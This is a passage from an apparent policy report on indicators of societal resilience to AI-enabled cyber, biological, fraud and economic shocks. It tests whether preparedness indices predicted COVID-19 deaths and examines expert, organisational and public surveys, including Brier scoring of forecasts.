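- halving every 30 days: 9% + 91% × 0.0625 ≈ 15%

In the second case, more than half of the exposed systems are past support, so faster patching would not protect them. The hospital has to replace them or cut them off from the network, which may take longer than 120 days. This is a reason to publish the share of systems past support alongside the time to patch.

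### Biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the buffer of four to seven months can't be assumed to apply to biology. Three indicators describe what a country could do with whatever time it has.

The share of DNA orders screened is the fraction that suppliers check against a list of dangerous sequences. The number of screened orders is easier to find than the total, since suppliers that do not screen have little reason to report their sales. A high share can be falsely reassuring. If suppliers screen 95% of orders, an attacker will look for a supplier that fills the other 5%. Screening can also miss a sequence that an AI model has altered so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. This is presumably why Gandhi and colleagues include AI-enabled updating of the screening among their indicators.

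Measuring how well suppliers screen DNA orders would avoid some of the problems with recording only whether the law requires screening, which is an input. Inspectors could place disguised orders for harmless DNA fragments that a good screening system should catch, and publish the share that suppliers refused.

The second indicator is the time a health authority takes to detect an outbreak after it starts. The public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives promotes a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven to complete the first response. Delays matter because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an authority that detects an outbreak on day 20 faces four times as many cases as one that detects it on day 12.

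Investigators have to work out an outbreak's start date afterwards, often from patients' memories. The average detection time also leaves out any outbreak that died away unnoticed, so a country with poor surveillance may look quick because it catches only the obvious ones. Better laboratories can lengthen the average for a time, as they begin to find outbreaks that had been spreading undetected for weeks.

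Time to a countermeasure is the time between identifying a pathogen and approving a vaccine or treatment for it. For COVID-19 it was just under 11 months, from the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 to the first British authorisation of a vaccine that December. The G7 has since backed a goal of 100 days. This indicator does not measure how many people have had the vaccine. Researchers also already knew a good deal about coronaviruses in 2020, so a countermeasure for a virus from a less familiar family could take longer.

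If dangerous biological capabilities spread as fast as general ones, the buffer would last about four months. A country that took 11 months to produce a vaccine would then need to start before the capability appeared to have the vaccine in time. Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines that work against many pathogens, factories that can expand quickly, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A country can prepare all of these in advance, without knowing which virus is coming.

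### Fraud, fakes and trust

Fraud losses are the money that victims lose to deception in a year, as recorded by police, banks or regulators. This outcome measure misses losses that victims are too embarrassed to report. A law requiring banks to compensate victims could raise the recorded total by giving people a reason to report, even if criminals stole no more than before. The total also doesn't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't, and victims often can't tell whether AI was used.

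Criminals also change channels. Email phishing started 22% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025. By then voice phishing, in which a caller talks a member of staff into giving access, had risen to 11%. A hospital that reported only how many malicious emails it blocked would miss this shift. Simulated attacks are a better test. Verizon found that their median rate of successful clicks was 40% higher when they arrived by voice or text message than by email, so staff who do well on an email exercise may still give their password to a caller posing as the head of IT.

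People's accuracy in spotting synthetic media is the share of real and fake items that they label correctly. If half the items are fake, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 60% is only slightly better than chance. Laboratory tests also use a much higher share of fakes than most people encounter. Suppose someone labels 90% of both real and fake clips correctly and sees 1,000 clips, of which 10 are fake. They catch 9 of the fakes but also reject 99 real clips, so only about 8% of the 108 clips they call fake are fake. A public campaign that made everyone more suspicious could help people catch more fakes while leading them to reject genuine warnings. Researchers should report separately how often people miss fakes and how often they reject real items, and repeat the test whenever a new generator appears.

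Researchers usually measure trust in official messages with surveys that ask people whether they would believe the government in an emergency, but people may act differently from how they answer. A city could send a test alert asking residents to confirm that they had received it, and count the replies within an hour. This would measure both how many people the alert reaches and how willing they are to respond, though replying to a test is much easier than leaving home when ordered to. Higher trust can also make people less safe, because if criminals can convincingly imitate the health ministry, the people who trust it most are the easiest to deceive.

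### Job loss

For job loss, the first candidate indicator is the share of displaced workers who receive income support. Legal coverage overstates this share because some eligible workers never claim. Suppose automation displaces 100 workers. If 30 are freelancers whom the scheme excludes and 20 of the others never claim, the law covers 70% but only 50% receive any money. The indicator doesn't measure how much workers receive or how long they wait for it, and it excludes young people who never found a first job.

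Speed of re-employment can be measured as the median number of weeks displaced workers take to find a job, or as the share back at work after six months. The median will be too low if statisticians calculate it only from people who found jobs, because that excludes those who gave up looking. Both measures count a programmer who now drives a delivery van for half her old salary as a success, so they need to be reported alongside a measure of earnings.

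The bigger problem is that average payment times in normal years show little about how an employment office would handle a sudden wave of claims. An office that can process 1,000 claims a week will pay promptly when 800 arrive. If 12,000 people lose their jobs in one week, the last of them will wait 12 weeks, even if no other claims arrive. A ministry could find this limit in advance by sending a batch of dummy claims through the system and timing the payments, just as the hospital could test its backups by restoring its records on a weekend.

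| Indicator | Shock | Current value | How often updated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Cyber | Mean of −7 days (2025) | Yearly | A few very early attacks can pull down the mean |
| Time to detect an intruder | Cyber | Median of 14 days (2025) | Yearly | A ransom note can end the count |
| Time to patch | Cyber | Median of 43 days (Verizon) or 9 days (Qualys), 2025 | Yearly | Says little about flaws that nobody fixes |
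| Essential systems past support | Cyber | No figure cited | When auditors count them | Treats isolated and exposed systems alike |
| Adaptation buffer, measured by the open-weight lag | Cyber | 6–7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026); 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | Irregularly | Looks backwards and depends on the test |
| Adaptation buffer, measured by the open-weight lag | General | 4 months (Epoch AI, May 2026) | Irregularly | May not apply to any particular threat |
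| DNA orders screened | Biological | No figure cited | No fixed schedule | Attackers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Time to detect an outbreak | Biological | No figure cited; target of 7 days | After outbreaks | Leaves out outbreaks that nobody noticed |
| Time to a countermeasure | Biological | Just under 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine (2020) | After major epidemics | Approval comes before most people get a dose |
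| Fraud losses | Information | No figure cited | Usually yearly | Many victims don't report |
| Accuracy in spotting synthetic media | Information | No figure cited | When researchers run a study | Goes out of date with each new generator |
| Trust in official messages | Information | No figure cited | With each survey | People may not act as they say they would |
| Displaced workers with income support | Economic | No figure cited | Depends on the country | Ignores the amount and the wait |
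| Speed of re-employment | Economic | No figure cited | Depends on the country | Normal years don't show the effect of a sudden wave |

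## Did preparedness scores predict what happened in past disasters?

Nobody can yet check these indicators against a severe AI-enabled attack, so the best evidence on whether preparedness scores predict outcomes comes from older kinds of disaster. COVID-19 provided an unusually good test because one set of scores was published weeks before the virus began to spread, and so could not have been adjusted to fit the deaths. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics.

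### How the index works

Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country and scored each answer from 0 to 100. According to *Estimating the potential for global dissemination of pandemic pathogens*, an average above 66.7 put a country in the top tier. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The first five mostly cover plans, laws, laboratories, staff and agreements. Risk environment covers the conditions in which officials would have to use them, such as government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence.

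The weights within a category were fairly even. In the prevention category, *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists weights from 14.4% for oversight of dangerous research to 19.5% for immunisation. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (2025) mentions complaints from some scholars that the index relies on public documents and favours topics, such as biosecurity, that matter more to rich countries.

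The first test of the index used deaths from before the pandemic. In 2020 Boyd, Wilson and Nelson found that for every 10 extra points, the share of a country's deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower. Boyd, Baker and Wilson cite this result in the index's favour in *The Global Health Security Index*. But the test is easy to pass, because most people in rich countries live long enough to die of heart disease or cancer, which lowers the share of deaths from infections regardless of emergency plans. The test also counts deaths from steady burdens such as malaria, which aren't shocks. *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index* describes a validation of the 2019 edition that found it sound overall but poor at identifying human-made threats, which would include an AI-assisted attack.

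### Why high scorers seemed to do worse

Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to report more COVID-19 deaths in the first half of 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between the Global Health Security Index and deaths per million people. The Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's assessment of national capacities, had a correlation of 0.37 with deaths. The United States ranked first in the index, but its death rate was more than twice the global average, according to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* by Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues.

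Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that countries with weak testing commonly undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. Suppose two countries of equal size each lose 10,000 people. If the first records 90% of these deaths and the second records 2%, the official totals are 9,000 and 200, and the first country's death rate appears 45 times as high.

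Age also affects the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and the countries with high scores tend to be rich ones with old populations. The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at 20 European countries and found that those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (−0.55).

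*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections for missing deaths and age one at a time, holding income constant. These are the results 300 days after each country's first reported case:

| Death rate used | Difference for each 10% on the index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
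| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Counting the missing deaths is enough to reverse the direction of the association. Even after both corrections, the evidence of a benefit at 300 days is borderline. It is stronger at 100 days, when the fully corrected death rate was 16% lower for each 10% increase on the index.

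### Correcting for age and unreported deaths

Ledesma and colleagues made the same two corrections for 183 countries over 2020 and 2021. They used excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, so a country didn't have to diagnose COVID-19 for a death to count. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

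ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at age i × country's population at age i)

Suppose the American rate is 0.5 deaths per 1,000 younger people and 10 per 1,000 older people. At those rates, a country with 900,000 younger and 100,000 older people would have 450 + 1,000 = 1,450 deaths, and one with 700,000 younger and 300,000 older people would have 350 + 3,000 = 3,350. If each country actually has 2,900 excess deaths, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2.0 in the younger country and about 0.87 in the older one, so the older country did much better for its age.

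The correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it, so countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people once age was taken into account. The index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries in age-corrected excess mortality (the square of −0.39). After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional 5 points on the index went with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79, so a country that scored 10 points higher than one with that ratio might have a ratio of about 1.37.

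This result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the association disappeared. Few countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia record deaths well enough for a direct count, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's.

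Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths. This is plausible, since a post-mortem study they cite from Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures. But a model that estimates deaths from a country's general conditions may have a built-in assumption that poor or badly run countries lose more people, in which case the index would partly be predicting that assumption.

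Researchers also disagree about how to adjust for income. In 2024, Dieleman, Hulland and colleagues argued in a critique that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income, and Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) published a reply. Rich countries score higher, so if an adjustment removes only part of the effect of income, the index will seem to predict outcomes better than it does. For example, an extra $1,000 per person probably buys more protection in Malawi than in Norway, but an adjustment that treats every dollar alike doesn't account for this.

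Several of the study's authors worked for NTI, which helps to produce the index, though they did publish the unfavourable check. Both their paper and NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* conclude that preparing saved lives. A comparison of countries over a single period can't establish that, because countries that write good emergency plans may also have other advantages.

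Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two other indices on the American states and the District of Columbia over three periods in 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on both indices reported more deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had lower excess mortality. Boyce found no other significant associations, so the results give little support to either index.

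### Islands

Many islands have low scores on the Global Health Security Index but had few deaths in the first two years of the pandemic because they could close their borders. Boyd and colleagues therefore analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other jurisdictions. They compared 2019 scores with age-standardised excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, controlling for income and corruption.

In an early version of the analysis, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was −0.53 for non-islands. For islands it was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. The published version also found that scores made no meaningful difference for islands, which lost an average of 59 people per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere.

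For a non-island that would otherwise lose 100 people per 100,000, Boyd and colleagues estimate that 10 more points on the index would mean 26.7 fewer deaths. They modelled the cube root of excess mortality, so the estimated benefit depends on the starting level. The cube root of 100 is 4.64 and that of 73.3 is 4.19, a fall of about 0.46. For a country that would otherwise lose 300 people per 100,000, the same fall gives:

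(∛300 − 0.46)³ ≈ (6.69 − 0.46)³ ≈ 242

That is about 58 fewer deaths per 100,000, more than twice the headline figure.

There is a good reason to separate the islands, but researchers thought of it after seeing how the pandemic went. Analysts who choose the groups afterwards are more likely to find one in which the index works. Before the pandemic, the index's designers had given credit to countries that avoided restricting trade and travel over infectious disease. Avoiding such restrictions is good behaviour under international health rules, but giving credit for it proved to be the wrong way to score an island in 2020.

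### Trust, corruption and effective government

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found that neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was associated with fewer infections or a lower share of deaths among those infected. The study covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and analysed these two outcomes separately, because a death rate combines them. It adjusted both for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as age structure, altitude and national income, before comparing them with 28 indicators, including the two preparedness scores.

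Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer COVID-19 infections, as did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people might have reduced infections worldwide by 40.3%, and doing the same for trust in government might have reduced them by 12.9%. Among richer countries, where vaccines were available, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates, which suggests one way trust could have reduced infections.

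There are reasons for caution about the trust result. Some of the surveys were done as late as 2021, so in some countries people may have trusted the government because it had handled the pandemic well. Trust in other people also tends to be higher where inequality and corruption are low, so it is hard to tell which of the three mattered. The infection numbers are also estimates. Afghanistan's was 988 per 1,000 people, with an uncertainty range of 507 to 1,111.

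The method may also have underestimated the effect of preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income and other background factors from the outcomes, but not from the index. In a straight-line model, this shrinks the result:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in the index that the background factors explain. If it is 0.5, the estimate is half the true effect. The estimates for trust would shrink too, though by less if trust is less correlated with income than the index is.

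The two studies agree more about politics than about preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues found that risk environment had the strongest correlation with age-adjusted deaths of any category (−0.59), and it was the only category still associated with fewer deaths when they used the other two sets of estimates. Rose and colleagues (2021), from the index's own team, had already tested the 2019 edition against the first 500 days of excess deaths, and the team's summary in GHS Index (2022) drew attention to social polarisation and governance. The evidence on trust is less consistent. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths after they adjusted for income, but trust in the government's medical advice was not.

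Some correlations from the same study are worth comparing, although the figures all depend on IHME's estimates:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

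Government effectiveness alone accounts for about 36% of the variation in deaths, compared with 15% for the whole index, which supports the earlier suggestion that officials should measure state capacity directly. The indicator for exercises records whether a country held them but gives little information about what anyone learned, so its low figure doesn't show that exercises are useless.

### Does it matter whether an index predicts?

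Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics judge preparedness indices by the wrong standard. They object partly to the critics' method, because total deaths on a given date don't show how a country's performance changed over time, how deaths differed between groups, or how much schooling and work people lost.

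Stoto and colleagues mainly argue that preparedness measures exist to find gaps and to hold governments to their promises under international health rules. In their view, a country needs capacities such as laboratories and plans, but it may still respond badly if its leaders don't use them well or the public doesn't cooperate. Countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders or trusting citizens, so the researchers think it reasonable for the measures to concentrate on capacities.

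This claim can be tested, because countries that lack a necessary capacity shouldn't do well. Many islands with low scores had few deaths, and Kavanagh and colleagues name Vietnam, Uruguay and Ethiopia among the countries that ranked below the United States but did better. Stoto and colleagues could answer that closing a border is also a capacity, or that these countries had the few capacities that mattered. Either answer may be right, but both imply that many items in the index weren't necessary, and the first implies that it leaves out at least one very useful capacity.

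Using preparedness scores to guide improvements rather than predict outcomes still requires evidence about outcomes, because a missing item is a gap only if filling it would make people safer. Sometimes the connection is obvious, as when a laboratory can't test for a virus. For less obvious items, such as signing an agreement or publishing a strategy, somebody has to show that countries that made the change did better afterwards.

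*Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* uses a design better suited to that question. Its difference-in-difference method compares how outcomes changed over time in different groups of countries, instead of comparing their levels once. According to Boyd and colleagues, the study covered 191 countries and found that higher scores prevented declines in childhood immunisation between 2020 and 2022. Keeping routine vaccinations going during a pandemic is also a more direct sign of resilience than a country's total deaths.

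Stoto and colleagues conclude from Ledesma and colleagues' result that the index is a good measure of resilience. They say the study controlled for the other categories when it measured the effect of risk environment, but it tested each category in a separate regression, with income as the only control in the main analysis. Countries with effective governments usually have better laboratories too, so the study can't show whether the laboratories themselves helped. Stoto and colleagues also don't mention that the association disappeared with the other estimates of deaths.

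Their defence works for a checklist, which a health ministry can use item by item. It is much weaker for a published ranking, which encourages readers to predict that the first country will be safer than the fiftieth.

### Storms and floods

Storms and floods strike the same region many times, which allows a different kind of test. Bakkensen and colleagues tested three resilience indices and two vulnerability indices this way in the southeastern United States. Besides the property damage and deaths already mentioned, they looked at disaster declarations. Only two of the five indices explained declarations in the direction that theory predicted.

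Each of these outcomes has its own bias. Damage in dollars is higher where houses are expensive, so a wealthy county can lose more money even if its residents recover easily. Most disasters kill few people in any one county, so the number of deaths depends heavily on chance. A federal disaster declaration normally requires a governor's request and the president's approval, so it partly reflects politics and the skill of the officials who apply. A county with an efficient emergency office might get more declarations because it is well prepared.

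An insurer interested in repair costs and a health department interested in deaths could therefore reasonably choose different indices for the same county.

### Testing a score of AI resilience

Anyone testing an AI resilience score will face the same choices. They should decide beforehand how to count losses, as with predictions for a single hospital, and also which period and groups of countries to use. Goldschmidt's correlations show how much the end date alone can matter.

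Reporting of cyberattacks will be at least as uneven as reporting of COVID-19 was, so a high count may only reflect good detection, as with Australia's businesses. Measuring disruption above the normal level, as excess deaths do for mortality, could avoid this problem. If a health service normally cancels 200 operations a week but cancels 900 in the week of an attack, the excess is 700, whether or not anyone identified the cause.

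Correcting for exposure is harder when the exposure is partly a choice. It is fair to adjust for age in an epidemic because governments can't change how old their populations are, but a hospital's dependence on its network is partly up to its managers, and adjusting for it could excuse managers who connected everything to a single system. Researchers could publish the losses with and without this correction, since the uncorrected figure shows how many patients suffered and the corrected one shows how well staff managed with the systems they had.

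Politics and trust will probably matter in an AI crisis too, for example when officials ask people to ignore a convincing fake message or to stay calm while banks are offline. Testers should therefore check whether any new score predicts losses better than a plain measure of government effectiveness does. If it doesn't, its AI-specific indicators have added nothing to the prediction.

Finally, 183 countries in one pandemic are not 183 separate tests. The same virus struck all of them, and its particular features, such as its danger to the old, affected every comparison. Suppose that an index predicts well in some kinds of shock and badly in others, so that its true correlation with losses varies between shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sampling adds an error of roughly 1/√n for n countries. The uncertainty about its average performance is then:

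- one shock, 183 countries: √(0.3² + 1/183) ≈ 0.31
- ten shocks, 20 countries each: √(0.3²/10 + 1/200) ≈ 0.12

Adding more countries would barely improve the first figure, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having seen only one shock. For AI, this is a reason to test a score on many smaller events, such as ransomware attacks and software failures in different years, rather than wait for a single global crisis. However, the ten shocks would have to include several kinds.

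## Surveys of experts, organisations and the public

Some studies linked trust to lower losses from COVID-19, but an inventory of plans and laws contains no measure of trust. Researchers have to ask people whether they would believe an official warning, or whether they know, as night staff, that their hospital has an emergency plan. Researchers also ask about things that nobody has yet observed, such as how well a country would handle a major cyberattack, and those answers are much harder to interpret.

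### What experts expect

Elon University in North Carolina regularly asks people who work on technology what they expect from it. For the latest round, reported in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, officials and philosophers, and 386 answered at least one question between December 2025 and February 2026. When asked whether and when AI systems would have "a significantly larger role than they do today" in everyday life and in society's main systems, 82% chose ten years or less and 13% chose 10 to 20 years. The report's summary incorrectly gives the second range as 20 to 30 years.

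The respondents were not a random sample. More than nine in ten of those invited didn't answer, and people who think AI matters were probably more willing to take part. Invitees could also pass the survey on to others. Of the 269 respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America.

The 82% is the share of respondents who chose that answer, not the probability that the change will happen. If every respondent thought the change was 60% likely within ten years, all of them might choose that answer, and the result would be 100%.

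Anderson and Rainie also asked "how resilient, if at all" the experts thought most people would be as AI became more involved in their lives and decisions. Of the experts, 10% answered very resilient, 43% somewhat, 36% a little and 9% not at all. In their summary, they highlight the 45% in the two lowest groups, although a small majority chose the two more hopeful answers. Respondents answered for whatever period they had chosen earlier, so the percentages combine expectations for the early 2030s and the 2040s. They may also have understood "resilient" differently. Many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and feel no need to be resilient. One expert might call such people very resilient because they carry on untroubled, while another might say they had given up control of their lives.

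None of the published multiple-choice questions covered institutions' ability to cope, so the evidence on that comes from 251 people's written answers, some only a sentence or two long. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) describes these respondents as calling for an "institutions-first" agenda. The law professor Fernando Barrio argues that AI moves power into opaque systems designed elsewhere, so resilience will stay fragile and unequal unless it becomes institutional and legal. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks individuals can't realistically find errors in complex systems alone and need courts, regulators and ombudspersons to take up their cases. If a hospital's AI system wrongly sent a patient home, for example, she would need somewhere to challenge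 the decision.

These are good arguments for stronger institutions, but they don't estimate how well the existing ones would perform. The essay prompt also included the question "What actions must we take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience?" People who answer a question like that will mostly call for action.

### How confident organisations are

For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed people with more direct experience of cyberattacks. The 804 qualified respondents, surveyed in 92 countries between August and October 2025, included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The Forum asked how confident they were in "the preparedness of the country in which you are based" if a serious cyber incident hit critical infrastructure. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had a much smaller sample.

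| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified respondents | 321 | 804 |
| Confident | 42% | 37% |
| Neutral | 32% | 32% |
| Not confident | 26% | 31% |

The World Economic Forum concludes that confidence "continues to erode". The figures are too uncertain to establish that. If both samples were random, the standard error of the five-point rise in respondents without confidence would be:

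√(0.31 × 0.69 / 804 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 321) ≈ 0.029

The rise is about 1.7 times its standard error, a little below the usual threshold of two. The samples also weren't random, so the mix of countries may have changed. In 2026, according to the World Economic Forum, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the share of respondents from the first region fell by 7 percentage points and the share from the second rose by 7, overall confidence would fall by 0.07 × (84 − 13), or about 5 points, even if nobody had changed their mind.

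The regional gap is too large for sampling alone to explain, but it doesn't show that the Middle East is better prepared. Respondents may judge their governments by different standards, or be more reluctant to criticise them in some countries than in others.

A difference between sectors looks more informative. The World Economic Forum found markedly lower confidence in national preparedness in the public sector, which runs much of the response. In the same survey, 23% of public bodies and international organisations called their own cyber resilience insufficient, compared with 11% of private ones. Officials may know about weaknesses that no published document mentions, or they may be generalising from underfunded offices. Either way, a minister would have good reason to ask them what is wrong.

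Respondents rated their own organisations much more favourably than their countries. The World Economic Forum reports that 64% said their organisation's resilience met its minimum requirements and 19% said it exceeded them. Both judgements could be right, since a national response depends on coordination as well as on each organisation, but overconfidence would produce the same pattern. Organisations also set their own requirements, so a hospital that allows itself a month to restore its patient records can easily exceed them. Among organisations that rated their resilience as high, only 44% simulated attacks or planned recovery exercises with their suppliers and other partners.

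To show that organisations are overconfident, researchers would have to compare how organisations rated themselves with what happened when criminals attacked them. The World Economic Forum contrasts organisations' growing confidence with the 2025 attacks that disrupted the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op, but doesn't say how those retailers had rated themselves beforehand.

Questions about facts leave less room for flattering answers. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of British organisations between August and December 2025. Only 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, though the share rose from 21% among the smallest businesses to 57% among medium-sized ones and 76% among large ones. Yet 72% of businesses said that senior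 management treated cybersecurity as a high priority, so at least 47% of all businesses (72 − 25) called it a high priority but had no formal plan.

The figure for large businesses matters more for national resilience, because a shop with three staff may not need a formal plan. About a quarter of large businesses had none. Preparation for AI was even less common. About 7% of all businesses had practices for managing AI's security risks, or 24% of the 31% that were using AI, adopting it or considering it.

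These answers are only claims. A business that says it has a plan may have an old one that nobody has read, which auditors could discover by asking to see it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also warns that its survey covers only breaches that organisations noticed and were willing to report, and doesn't fully capture rare, very expensive ones. Businesses gave a median cost of £0 for their most disruptive breach. In the same period, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and, by an estimate the World Economic Forum cites, cost the British economy £1.9 billion. A random sample of businesses will almost always miss such an attack, even though it may account for much of the year's damage.

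### What the public expects from government

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks representative samples of the public about their trust in institutions. Its *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) covers 33 member countries and five candidates for membership. On average across the members, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) reports that New Zealand's sample was 2,004 people, surveyed from September to November 2025. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

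The OECD found that 51% of respondents thought it likely that government institutions were ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency, evidently including some who don't otherwise trust their government. It also found that people tend to trust the police, courts, local government and civil service more than the national government, so residents might take a warning about fake emergency messages more seriously if it came from the local police than from a minister.

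Fewer people trusted governments with personal data when the question mentioned AI. OECD's *Trust in government* found that 52% of respondents thought agencies were likely to use personal data only for legitimate purposes. The share who believed governments would protect personal information when using AI was 20 points lower, at about 32%. If a health ministry used AI to trace the victims of a data theft, many of them might be unwilling to give it more information.

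The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the same question in a separate survey. *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% trusted the federal government, which would place the country 31st out of 39. National averages can also hide the people whom officials will find hardest to reach. Across its members, the OECD found lower trust among women, younger adults and people with little formal education.

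The OECD presents these perceptions as a complement to indicators of how well governments perform. They are most useful where a response depends on the public's cooperation, such as when officials ask people to stay off the phone network or ignore a fabricated video. But high expectations of government can reduce preparation at home, because someone who expects the army to deliver water has less reason to store any. Researchers would therefore need to ask about household supplies separately.

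A survey of household preparedness should ask about quantities. A family of four that needs three litres of water per person per day needs 36 litres for three days. If it has 12 litres, it might honestly say it is prepared, though the water would last one day. For AI-related shocks, the survey could also ask whether households have cash in case card payments fail, a paper record of each person's medicines, and a password that relatives can use to check that a voice on the phone is real.

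Measuring people's understanding of AI needs similar care. Most people who have heard of voice cloning will say they know about it, but some of them would still send money to a caller who sounded like their daughter. An interviewer could describe such a call and ask what the respondent would do, which is harder to bluff. Anderson and Rainie asked their experts what share of digitally connected people would master eight skills, including telling fact from fiction, but left the answers out of their report.

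### How to make an answer checkable

Respondents in all of these surveys face no penalty for being wrong. An executive who is "confident" in the national response can remain so after almost any attack, because the question doesn't define a successful response. Researchers could instead ask for the probability that, if ransomware shuts down a hospital's patient records, doctors will be able to use them again within 72 hours.

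After an attack, they can grade the answer with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the hospital restores the service in time and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the records are back on time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they aren't.

The squaring gives respondents a reason to be honest. Suppose a manager really believes that the chance is 0.8. She can expect a score of 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.16. Exaggerating or hedging would give her a worse average:

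| Probability she states | Score if restored in time | Score if not | Average she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Averaging scores over many forecasts reveals overconfidence. If managers at ten hospitals each give a 0.8 probability of restoring their records in time but only five succeed, their average score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34. They would have done better by all saying 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

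The score from one attack is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. For someone whose forecasts of 0.8 are accurate, the standard error of the average score after n separate attacks is 0.24 / √n, or about 0.05 after 25 attacks. Twenty-five attacks are therefore barely enough to distinguish her expected score of 0.16 from the 0.25 of someone who always says 0.5. Few hospitals will suffer that many, so researchers would have to pool forecasts from many hospitals or add planned trials in which staff restore the records from backup on a weekend. Forecasts for attacks that never happen would go unscored.

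The Brier score measures how accurate a manager's forecast is, not how safe the hospital is. A manager who gives a probability of 0 and then fails to restore the records gets a perfect score, even though patients are still waiting, so researchers should publish the outcomes next to the scores. Someone other than the manager should decide when the service counts as restored, since a manager who has forecast success has an interest in declaring it early. The forecasts should stay sealed until the period ends, because a published list of hospitals whose managers expect to fail would help criminals choose their targets.

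The same approach could test whether people follow advice as often as they say they will. Before a city sends out a test alert, it could ask 1,000 residents how likely they are to reply within an hour. If their average answer is 70% but only 400 reply in time, the survey overstated cooperation by 30 percentage points, and officials could use that gap to correct the next survey about alerts.

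## Stress tests of banks and other critical sectors

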